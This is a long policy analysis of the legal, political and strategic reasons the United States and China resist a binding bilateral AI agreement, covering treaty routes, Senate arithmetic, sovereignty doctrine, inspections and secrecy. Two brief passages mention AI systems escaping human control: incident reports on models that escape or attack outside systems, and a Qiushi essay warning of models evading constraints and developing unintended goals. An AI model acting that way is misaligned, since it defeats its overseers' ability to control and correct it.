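The United States resists a binding AI agreement with China mostly for political and strategic reasons. President Trump dislikes limits on AI from any source, and many American officials and analysts believe the country leads in AI and could lose that lead under an agreement. American law gives a president several ways to make a binding agreement, and he could make a modest one without a vote in Congress. The law still matters because it determines how many people outside the White House he would have to persuade.

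### Four routes to a commitment

A treaty takes the longest. American officials negotiate and sign a text, and the president sends it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee then holds hearings and drafts a resolution of approval. Senators can attach conditions, as they did with the chemical weapons treaty. If two-thirds of the senators present vote in favour, the president can choose whether to ratify it. None of these steps has a deadline. The nuclear test-ban treaty has been before the Senate since 1997.

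Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation in both houses, before or after the president signs it. American lawyers classify the result as an executive agreement. Most trade deals are approved this way. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate in 1993 with 61 votes, too few for a treaty. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, but Congress has set rules that exempt trade deals from this requirement, and it could do the same for AI.

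Arms control offers a precedent for seeking approval from both houses of Congress instead of the Senate alone. In 1972 both houses approved President Nixon's five-year agreement with the Soviet Union to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers. Justice Department lawyers later concluded, in an opinion reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site, that Congress can authorize a president to make substantial changes to American obligations under an existing arms control treaty. There is no AI treaty to change, but the opinion undercuts the idea that only the Senate has a say over weapons agreements. Senators have resisted this approach, declaring several times when they approved later arms treaties that they would consider important military limits only as treaties. A future Senate could ignore those declarations.

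A president can make some international agreements alone. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld one that Franklin Roosevelt had made with Moscow through an exchange of letters. But these executive agreements cannot override a statute. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one with Canada about potatoes because it conflicted with a federal statute. The State Department must report such agreements to Congress afterwards.

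This third route would be enough for the AI incident channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The binding agreement took effect on signature, without a vote in Congress. Trump could make September's promise legally binding in the same way, so American law does not explain why he has left it as a political commitment.

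The last route, a political commitment, needs no approval, but any later president can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Presidents also withdraw from treaties without asking the Senate, and Trump left the INF Treaty this way. A Senate vote is hard to win, but it would therefore give China less protection than that difficulty suggests.

### The rule against militarily significant limits

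The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 created an agency to work on disarmament and included a safeguard against officials bargaining away American weapons on their own. The safeguard's current version, in the US Code as published by GovInfo, bars any action under that law "or any other Act" that would oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless a treaty or further legislation by Congress authorizes it. A president therefore cannot accept such a limit alone, but he can seek legislation instead of a treaty, which would need the votes of 67 senators.

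Whether the rule would cover an AI agreement depends on what the agreement limits. It would almost certainly cover a ban on weapons that choose targets without human approval, because the ban would restrict what the armed forces may deploy. It probably would not cover a duty to report accidents, since that limits no weapon.

A cap on training frontier models is harder to classify. The Act's definition of arms control covers "armaments of all kinds", but the Act does not define an armament. A lawyer for the administration could argue that a model owned by a private company is a commercial product, which the Pentagon buys much as it buys trucks. A sceptical senator could answer that the same model helps analysts read intelligence and find weaknesses in enemy networks, so capping it would also limit the armed forces. The senator would have the better argument if the cap covered models that the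 military trains or buys. Exempting those models would probably take the agreement outside the rule, but it would also leave out the systems that each government most fears in the other's hands.

The rule may also have a loophole. It applies to action "pursuant to" an Act of Congress, so a president's lawyers might argue that it does not cover agreements he makes under his own constitutional powers. That reading would leave the rule with little effect, because presidents negotiate arms agreements under those powers anyway.

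A court probably wouldn't settle the matter. In 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a suit by Senator Barry Goldwater, who had tried to stop President Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. Members of Congress who thought a president had broken the rule would have to use funding and legislation to oppose him instead.

### Could an AI treaty win 67 votes?

If all 100 senators are present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. The usual cautionary example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected by 48 votes to 51 on 13 October 1999, with one senator voting "present".

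Opponents of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 doubted that monitors could detect very small nuclear tests, and they worried that American warheads would become unreliable without testing. The political circumstances were also unusually bad. President Bill Clinton's supporters had demanded a vote for two years, then discovered that they would lose it. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but the Republican leadership held the vote after a short debate. The treaty failed partly because the president had not built enough support beforehand, so the vote may exaggerate how hostile senators are to arms control.

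| Treaty | Senate vote | Republicans in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 74–26 | 29 | Approved |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 48–51 | 4 | Rejected |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 13 | Approved |
| Rights of people with disabilities, 2012 | 61–38 | 8 | Rejected |

Before the November 2026 midterms, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47, according to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026). From January 2027 the Democratic caucus will have 56 seats, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026), including two senators who caucus with the party, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). An AI treaty would still need 11 Republican votes even if every member of the caucus supported it. The chemical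 weapons treaty and New START each won at least that many, but the other two treaties in the table did not.

All four votes took place under Democratic presidents. Republican senators have been much more willing to approve arms treaties from presidents of their own party. The INF Treaty passed by 93 to 5 under Ronald Reagan, and a 2002 treaty with Russia on nuclear warheads by 95 to 0 under George W. Bush. If Trump submitted an AI treaty and all 44 Republicans backed him, he would need 23 Democrats. Democrats have usually voted for arms control, though some would hesitate to give him a victory or would want tougher terms. Democrats will also control the Senate's timetable.

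Legislation looks easier to pass, since with special rules like those for trade it would need only a simple majority in each house. Altimari and Lesniewski reported that Democrats had won commanding majorities in both. Without such rules, a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. But Congress cannot negotiate with Beijing, and it could not easily force an agreement on an unwilling president.

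There is little direct evidence of how senators would vote on an AI treaty. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. Many were defending the states' powers, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on China, but it suggests that the Senate is less hostile to AI rules than the White House is.

### From the Bricker Amendment to "globalist regulation"

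The sovereignty argument in American politics is older than the United Nations, but it took its modern form in the early 1950s. John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, feared that presidents would use treaties to bypass Congress and the states and change American law. He and his allies often pointed to a case about migratory birds. Federal courts had struck down a law protecting the birds because they thought Congress lacked the power to pass it. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1920, which seemed to mean that a treaty could give Congress powers it did not otherwise have.

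Bricker proposed a constitutional amendment in 1951. The best-known version would have voided any treaty that conflicted with the Constitution, required separate legislation before a treaty could operate as domestic law, and restricted executive agreements. Some of his supporters were Southern senators who feared that human rights treaties would give the federal government grounds to attack racial segregation. President Dwight Eisenhower fought the amendment because it would have weakened his control of foreign policy. In February 1954 a milder version failed by 60 votes to 31, one short of the two-thirds it needed.

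Three years later the Supreme Court removed the best argument for the amendment by ruling that no agreement with a foreign power can take away rights protected by the Constitution. Military courts had tried the wives of American servicemen overseas without a jury, relying partly on agreements with the host countries. Bricker's political successors still distrusted international bodies. In 2012 they helped defeat a disability rights treaty that drew heavily on existing American law, partly by warning that a UN committee might interfere with parents who homeschool their children.

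Trump's officials have applied the same suspicion to AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He preferred to rely on cooperation among statesmen and the "independence and sovereignty of nations", according to a United Nations transcript. He repeated the rejection in Delhi the following February, arguing that AI governance "must be local" and telling governments not to join international efforts that were purely symbolic or sacrificed national self-determination (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

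These statements reject a global authority, which Washington and Beijing would not need for an agreement between themselves. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, drew roughly this distinction in June 2026. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that he was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working more closely with other countries on some technological and cyber threats. In September, Trump likewise told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported, and two days later he agreed to the dialogue and incident channel with Xi.

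Trump went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). His objection to "anything to control and stifle SI" applies regardless of who does the regulating. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, described the speech as opposing stringent regulation generally.

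Sovereignty alone does not explain US resistance, because Trump has also resisted AI rules at home. When technology executives called for guardrails in September, he answered that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Part of the explanation is that his administration has doubted the danger, which gives it little reason to accept either domestic or international rules. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connected the administration's opposition to global rules with Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk as an ideological fixation.

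The United States sincerely objects to a world AI agency on sovereignty grounds, but those grounds only weakly explain the lack of a bilateral agreement with China. A change of mind about the danger of AI could matter more than redesigning the legal text. Trump's claim after Shenzhen that he and Xi would draw up safety rules suggests his views could change.

### McBride and Thierer's case against AI treaties

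Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think-tank, gave a fuller argument than the president has. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (January 2025), they wrote that talking to other countries about AI safety is wise but that "it would be foolish for the United States to tie its own hands". They based their case on free speech, the American lead in AI and the likelihood that rivals would cheat.

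They argued that a global agreement limiting what AI systems can do might also limit what people can say and learn with them. Governments would have to agree on what makes a model "safe" or "fair", although people disagree about this even within one country. American negotiators might then face pressure to give up First Amendment protections against government control of speech.

The danger is real for some kinds of agreement. China requires AI services to follow rules on political content, and an American negotiator could not accept anything similar. But under the 1957 ruling, no treaty can override the First Amendment, so a clause that violated it would fail in an American court. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but they give governments more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A rule about a model's answers on Taiwan would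 therefore probably be unconstitutional, while a limit on the computing power used to train the model, or a duty to report its theft, would be much more likely to survive a challenge. Washington and Beijing would not have to agree on fairness to adopt such limits, just as the American and Soviet governments could agree on missile counts despite agreeing about very little else.

McBride and Thierer's second premise was that the United States clearly led in AI and that its security depended on staying ahead. They argued that accepting new limits would give other countries time to catch up with the United States or overtake it. They acknowledged that the country could lose its lead and accused China of working to undermine that lead.

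That premise was already in question when the article appeared. Nine days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a freely downloadable model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best on mathematics and programming tests. Chinese developers have stayed close since, and by late 2026 their best models were some months behind the best American ones. American officials still describe the lead as comfortable. In Delhi, Kratsios said that American AI services were more capable and cost-effective than their competitors for nearly every application, and that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. That spending is an advantage, but it does not show how long American models will stay ahead of Chinese ones.

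A small American lead can support either side of the argument. It makes a unilateral pause more dangerous, because China would need only months to pass the United States. It also makes racing less useful for safety, because American companies would have little time to deal with a dangerous new capability before a Chinese company had it too. Kratsios hinted that foreign breakthroughs are copied from American work. If he is right, each American advance also helps foreign competitors, and faster American development will widen the lead less than its supporters hope.

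The best reply to the second premise is that an agreement would limit China as well. McBride and Thierer mostly describe the United States slowing down while its rivals do not, which is a good argument against limiting only American companies. A limit on training that both countries kept would favour the leader, so Beijing has more reason to object to it than Washington does. The United States would lose from such a limit only if it expected to pull further ahead without one, or if China secretly broke it.

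Their third premise is that China would cheat. They wrote that countries "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that global AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". The Soviet biological weapons programme strongly supports this view, but the INF Treaty is equally strong evidence against it, because the Soviet Union was illiberal and still destroyed the missiles the treaty banned.

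"Never" is therefore too strong, but the worry behind it is reasonable. An American company that broke the rules would risk press exposure, lawsuits, congressional hearings and protests from its own employees. A Chinese company that broke them with its government's approval would have much less to fear. An agreement that nobody checked would probably restrain the United States more than China. McBride and Thierer doubted that either country would allow the access needed for checking, because inspectors might need to examine models, data and proprietary code. Their second and third premises, and therefore the strength of their case, depend on whether verification is practical.

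They also cited China's refusal to endorse a non-binding text on military AI in 2024 as evidence that it would not join a serious agreement. The United States declined to sign the Paris summit statement a few months later. These refusals are weak evidence of what either government would accept in a narrower deal it had helped write.

### What a deal would require of American companies

A binding agreement would create duties for the US government, but private companies build the country's most advanced models. The government could not promise China that American models would stay within a limit unless it had the legal power to stop OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from exceeding it.

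Ratifying a treaty would usually not give the government the power to make AI companies comply. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that a treaty obligation does not automatically become a rule that American courts will enforce. For most purposes Congress must pass a law to carry it out, as it did for the chemical weapons treaty. An AI treaty could therefore win 67 Senate votes and still leave companies free to ignore it until Congress passed that law. An agreement approved by legislation avoids this problem, because Congress can accept the agreement and regulate the companies in the same bill.

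The burden on companies would depend on what the United States promised. To support an incident hotline with China, companies would need to tell the government quickly when a model escaped their control, attacked an outside system or was stolen. A 2025 California law generally gives large developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. A hotline would need much faster reports, and officials would have to decide how much of each report to share with Beijing.

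A limit on training would require developers to announce large training runs in advance, keep records of their chips and computing use, and stop if they reached the limit. An agency would need the staff to check those records and the authority to impose penalties. President Biden took a first step in 2023 with an executive order that used a Cold War law on defence production to require reports on the largest training runs. The order did not restrict training itself, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

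Inspections would raise constitutional questions, most routinely under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but they can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. Congress could write similar rules for data centres. Inspectors can enter some businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, without a warrant because the government has long regulated them closely. AI companies have no such history, and in 2015 the court refused to extend that exception to hotels. A surprise visit based on a Chinese accusation would be harder to justify than a scheduled one. Congress required stronger evidence for chemical inspections of that kind.

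The Fifth Amendment protects property, which can include trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if the government discloses trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. A frontier model's weights, the numerical values that make it up, may be worth billions of dollars. If an inspection exposed them, the government could owe enormous compensation, and the damage to national security would be worse. A company could also challenge a limit on training as a seizure of its property, but American courts rarely uphold such claims when the business keeps substantial value.

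The First Amendment could apply to reporting rules as well as limits on models. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies describe how they handled hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to report computing use should be easier to defend because the information is more factual and less political. The powers of the states are a smaller obstacle than Bricker would have expected. In 2014 the Supreme Court narrowed the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, after federal prosecutors used it against a woman who spread irritants on her rival's door handle and car. The Court left its old ruling on migratory birds in place. Because frontier AI is a national business, Congress can regulate it under its ordinary power over interstate commerce without relying on a treaty.

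Officials could avoid some of these disputes by getting companies to agree to inspections in advance. The government buys AI services and controls exports of advanced chips, so it could make access for inspectors a condition of federal contracts or export licences. American officials could also lead each visit, with foreign inspectors as observers, so that no foreigner exercised government authority over an American company. A company that wanted neither federal contracts nor export licences could still refuse, and then the inspectors would need a warrant.

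## Why does China resist a binding AI agreement?

The Chinese government calls for more international AI governance than the American government does, but none of its published proposals would let an outsider inspect a Chinese laboratory or rule on whether China had kept a promise. Chinese officials consider these positions consistent because they think sovereign states should write the rules together, preferably at the United Nations, and each state should then apply them at home. Under that arrangement, a country could take on an obligation without any outside supervision.

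This doctrine explains the form of agreement China prefers, but not why China has made no binding agreement with Washington, even a modest one. Two other reasons probably matter more. Chinese officials suspect that limits on AI would preserve the American lead, and China's political system treats much ordinary information as secret.

### From the Five Principles to AI

Accounts of China's sovereignty doctrine usually start with the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India wrote into a 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet. The first is "mutual respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty", and another is non-interference in internal affairs. China later put all five in the preamble to its constitution. For about a century, until 1943, British and American courts in China had tried British and American citizens under treaties that China signed after military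 defeats. The principles had an obvious appeal after that experience, and foreign judges and inspectors still remind many Chinese people of it. But the Five Principles are compatible with binding agreements, since they first appeared in one.

Chinese officials later applied the idea to the internet. In June 2010, less than three months after Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results, the State Council (China's cabinet) declared that the internet within Chinese territory was under Chinese sovereignty. Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of "cyber sovereignty" in December 2015, when he told a conference in Wuzhen that countries had the right to "independently choose their own path of cyber development" and their own way of regulating the internet. In practice, the Chinese authorities decide which foreign websites people can reach and which data companies may send abroad.

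Xi extended the doctrine to AI in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Under the initiative, countries supplying AI to others should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws", and every country has an equal right to develop the technology. The initiative also condemns "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Chinese term for sanctions, which here covers American controls on chips. It comes closest to verification when it calls for AI that "can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". It does not specify who would do the reviewing, so a Chinese regulator checking a Chinese company would be enough.

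China's later proposals also leave out how compliance would be checked. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan at a conference in Shanghai that listed respect for sovereignty among its principles and recommended testing for risks and sharing information about threats. The plan included no inspectors and no procedure for a country that suspected another of cheating. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai in 2026. At the 2026 conference, Xi called for "technical monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He did not say in that passage who would monitor whom.

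China prefers the United Nations partly on principle and partly for convenience. It has a veto in the Security Council, and in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote, it can usually count on support from many developing countries. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping poorer states build AI capacity. Such resolutions are not binding, so China can lead the discussion there at little risk.

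### The South China Sea ruling

China's best-known refusal to accept outside judgment concerned the South China Sea. The Philippines began an arbitration case in January 2013, after China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef off the main Philippine island. Both countries belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one party take another to arbitration without its consent to the particular case. The convention allows some exceptions, which China had used in 2006 to exclude disputes about sea boundaries, historic titles, military activities and law enforcement. China returned the Philippine notice and took no part in the hearings.

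In a December 2014 position paper, the Chinese government argued that the real dispute was about who owned the islands, which the convention does not cover, and that the two countries had already agreed to negotiate. It also argued that even if the convention did apply, the Philippine claims were part of a dispute over a sea boundary, a type of dispute China had excluded from arbitration. The five arbitrators disagreed, reasoning that they could decide whether a reef counts as an island without deciding who owns it or drawing any boundary.

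On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on nearly every point. China had claimed historic rights to resources inside its "nine-dash line", which covers most of the South China Sea. The arbitrators found no legal basis for those rights where they exceeded what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights by obstructing fishing and building an artificial island. China's foreign ministry declared the award "null and void" the same day.

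China's refusal to accept the South China Sea arbitration is hard to defend in law. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a tribunal decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction, and its award binds a party that stays away. The Chinese Society of International Law nonetheless defended the refusal in a book-length critique in 2018, arguing that the arbitrators had split a single territorial dispute into parts so that each would fall under the convention. Chinese officials also complained that a Japanese judge had appointed four of the five arbitrators, though he did so because China had declined to choose its own.

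A Chinese official considering an AI treaty could conclude from this that it matters who interprets the treaty. China had protected itself with written exceptions, and outsiders then read them narrowly. That gives China little reason to avoid treaty obligations in general, and it still regards itself as a party to the convention.

China is not unusual in rejecting an international ruling. After Nicaragua brought a case against it at the International Court of Justice, the United States withdrew from the proceedings, lost in 1986, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China has also accepted outside judgment when the stakes were lower. After losing a World Trade Organization case in 2014 over its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, it removed the quotas and duties within about a year. Chinese leaders would almost certainly treat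 frontier AI more like territory than trade. However, an agreement with the United States would not need a tribunal, so the ruling China rejected is more useful for deciding how to draft an agreement than for predicting whether China would sign it.

### The smaller-arsenal argument

The nuclear precedent is more of an obstacle, because China refused any limits on its nuclear weapons. During his first term, Trump wanted China to join the United States and Russia in a three-way treaty. China did not attend when American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, so the American envoy put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and posted a photograph. Two weeks later Fu Cong, who headed the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, replied that China would gladly join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew it would not. He estimated that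 the American arsenal was about twenty times the size of China's.

Beijing has kept to this position. In August 2025 the foreign ministry called three-way talks "neither reasonable nor realistic". Reuters noted that the Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 did not mention a reduction treaty.

Chinese officials usually state their argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

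1. The countries with the largest arsenals have a special responsibility to cut first.
2. China has a much smaller force, which it keeps only to retaliate after a nuclear attack.
3. A treaty with equal ceilings would require either huge American and Russian cuts, which neither country has offered, or a Chinese build-up. A treaty that froze current numbers would make China's inferiority permanent.
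4. Inspections would cost China more than the others, because a small force survives partly by being hard to find.

So China should stay out until the other two come down close to its level.

The third step is the best, because a freeze would have turned a temporary inequality into a legal one. The fourth also has some merit. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear specialist, argued in 2013 that China's deterrent had long depended on an attacker's uncertainty about whether it could destroy every Chinese missile.

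The second step has weakened as China has built more weapons. Its stockpile is now roughly a sixth the size of the American one. China has also changed its conditions for joining disarmament. In 1982 its foreign minister told the United Nations that other nuclear states should join once the two superpowers had stopped making nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. Washington and Moscow have since cut their arsenals by more than four-fifths from their Cold War peaks, although both still produce and modernise weapons. China now asks for "drastic" cuts without giving a number.

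Beijing has also used this argument to avoid talks about nuclear risk, though it applies only to reductions and freezes. China suspended such talks with the United States in July 2024 for a different reason, to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2009 China agreed with Russia, whose arsenal is far larger than its own, that each would notify the other before launching a ballistic missile, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. China can evidently accept a binding duty to warn a stronger nuclear power, at least a friendly one.

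### Would an AI limit keep China in second place?

Chinese commentators already make a similar argument about AI. Before the Washington summit, Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, argued that the Americans wanted global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage (Asia Times, 2026). Whether such rules would have that effect depends on the kind of limit they set.

If each country promised to build nothing more capable than its current best model, Chinese models would stay some months behind American ones for as long as the agreement lasted. If both countries instead accepted the same ceiling, set somewhat above the best American model, American developers would reach it first and have to stop, and Chinese developers could then catch up. A common ceiling would therefore help China, and the United States would have more reason to object.

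| Limit | Effect on the gap | Force of China's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Each country stops at its current best model | Gap stays as it is | Strong |
| Each country keeps its current number of AI chips | American advantage in hardware stays as it is | Strong |
| Same ceiling for both, with American chip controls still in force | China catches up, but more slowly and at greater cost | Moderate |
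| Same ceiling for both, without chip controls | China can catch up | Weak |
| Duty to report serious incidents | None | Very weak |

The table leaves out computing power, and American companies have far more of it than Chinese ones. Even if both countries had equally good models, one that could run ten times as many copies would have an advantage. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (Fudan University, 2026) cites Stanford figures that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March, while private investment in AI was about 23 times higher in the United States. A ceiling on models alone would not change the investment gap.

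Being second may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. A few hundred warheads that survive an attack can deter a country that has thousands, so China could accept a smaller nuclear force for decades. Nobody knows whether second place in AI would be as tolerable. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If Chinese leaders believe him, they have a stronger reason to refuse a freeze on AI than they ever had to refuse one on warheads.

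China is not nearly as far behind in AI as it was in nuclear weapons in 2020. In *从技术变革到全球治理*, an essay for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li (2026) noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come fourth out of 189 in an independent comparison in July, and concluded that the gap with the United States was still narrowing. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a freeze now, but it might accept one later. In the nuclear argument, by contrast, China waits for the others to reduce their arsenals.

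American officials have given Beijing grounds for suspicion. The Fudan researchers pointed to Bessent's statement in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead" and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". A Chinese negotiator who believes him will assume that any limit the Americans propose would keep them ahead.

In September, China criticised an American proposal to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's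 AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

Amodei openly combined the two aims, and someone who fears both runaway AI and Chinese dominance could consistently hold both. But China's second-place argument predicts this combination of a limit on everyone and a further limit on China. Some Western analysts shared this concern. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think-tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) wanted governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

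### Secrecy, the party and the army

Chinese law makes it risky to show foreigners almost anything connected with advanced technology. The state secrets law covers science and technology as well as defence, and a revision in force since May 2024 added "work secrets", which fall short of state secrets but could still cause harm if leaked. Since July 2023 the counter-espionage law has covered any documents or data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), by a former China analyst at the Pentagon, describes China as already hard for outsiders to study and becoming harder.

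A Chinese engineer who answered an inspector's questions without clear permission could therefore face prison. But the leadership could give that permission, and one episode suggests that it will if the consequences of refusing are serious enough. For more than a decade, China cited secrecy and sovereignty to keep American regulators from examining the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress then passed a law threatening to remove those companies from American exchanges. In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong going through the files. Audit papers are much less sensitive than the inner workings of a frontier model, but China's laws did not prevent the inspections once the leadership wanted to allow them.

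Approving a treaty is much simpler in China than in the United States. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and it is very unlikely to reject one that the party leadership supports, so approval depends mainly on whether the leadership wants the agreement.

China's government wants, above all, to keep the Communist Party in power. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks of AI that put political security first. He wrote that hostile forces could use AI to produce rumours and harmful information cheaply and in bulk, according to a summary by 金融界 (2026) in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*. The other five risks were cyberattacks, theft of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. He did not list loss of human control over AI. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: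 PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, highlighted the threat that Chen's ministry sees to the party's governing position. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, argued that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve party control.

Party control directly affects inspections. Chinese standards issued in 2024 call for developers to keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and at least 500 test questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, many of them political. Foreign inspectors examining a Chinese model's safety measures would probably come across its censorship as well. They could agree to avoid that material, just as chemical inspectors do not read unrelated company files, but safety and censorship rules would be hard to separate when both are trained into the same model.

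The connection between civilian and military research is a further difficulty. Xi made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015 to let the army draw on private companies and universities, and the government's 2017 AI plan called for civilian and military institutions to share their results. A visit to a civilian laboratory might therefore expose defence work, and an American government would not trust a promise that covered only civilian models. Fusion is often incomplete in practice, and the Pentagon buys from American AI companies too. Still, an American company can refuse a military contract and argue about it in public, which a Chinese company could hardly do.

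China's distrust also extends to American checks on goods it buys. American rules of January 2026 require certain advanced chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The Fudan researchers wrote that this requirement increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting the tests could amount to recognising Washington's authority over supply chains. If Beijing suspects sabotage when Americans test their own chips, it will be very nervous about Americans connecting equipment to a Chinese data centre.

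China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspection is possible despite these obstacles. But that convention could draw on decades of agreed practice about what inspectors need to see, and no comparable practice exists yet for AI.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The best evidence that some of China's leaders worry about AI itself is an essay published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), signed with what is probably a pen name, lists the familiar dangers of faked recordings, attacks on power and water systems, and military algorithms that make mistakes. It then says, in what it calls a more alarming development, that frontier models are already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans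 did not intend and even threaten human survival.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve themselves, or build better successors, faster and faster. The idea has been common among Western researchers worried about AI for decades, but it was new in a publication of this rank. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article also cautions that some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan wrote that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

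The essay carries some weight because *Qiushi* is published by the party's Central Committee, and its editors would not print a warning about human extinction by accident. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in a shorter article on 27 November, which also suggests that printing it was deliberate. But a signed commentary ranks well below a speech by Xi or a party decision, and Xi's words in Shenzhen were milder and did not mention survival.

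The rest of the essay was much more conventional. Qing Yuan defended each sovereign state's right to choose a model of governance that suits its conditions, and opposed forcing a single regulatory template on everyone. The essay blamed "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for a loss of trust that was holding back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. It recommended starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It did not propose inspections, a limit on training or slower development.

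If AI might threaten human survival, cooperation on flood warnings will do little about it directly. According to the essay, small projects build the trust needed for larger ones. That is reasonable diplomacy in general, and many arms control relationships began that way, but it fits badly with the essay's complaint that governance is too slow for the technology.

### Is the concern sincere?

Some sceptics think China's governance proposals are mainly a way to gain influence. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, and hosting the new organisation in the same city gives it an advantage in shaping the organisation's work. An article from the Center for a New American Security, summarised in Pitt Cyber's *What We're Reading*, argued that Chinese-built AI infrastructure would keep developing countries in China's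 sphere of influence. China's proposals so far have won support in those countries without restricting any Chinese company.

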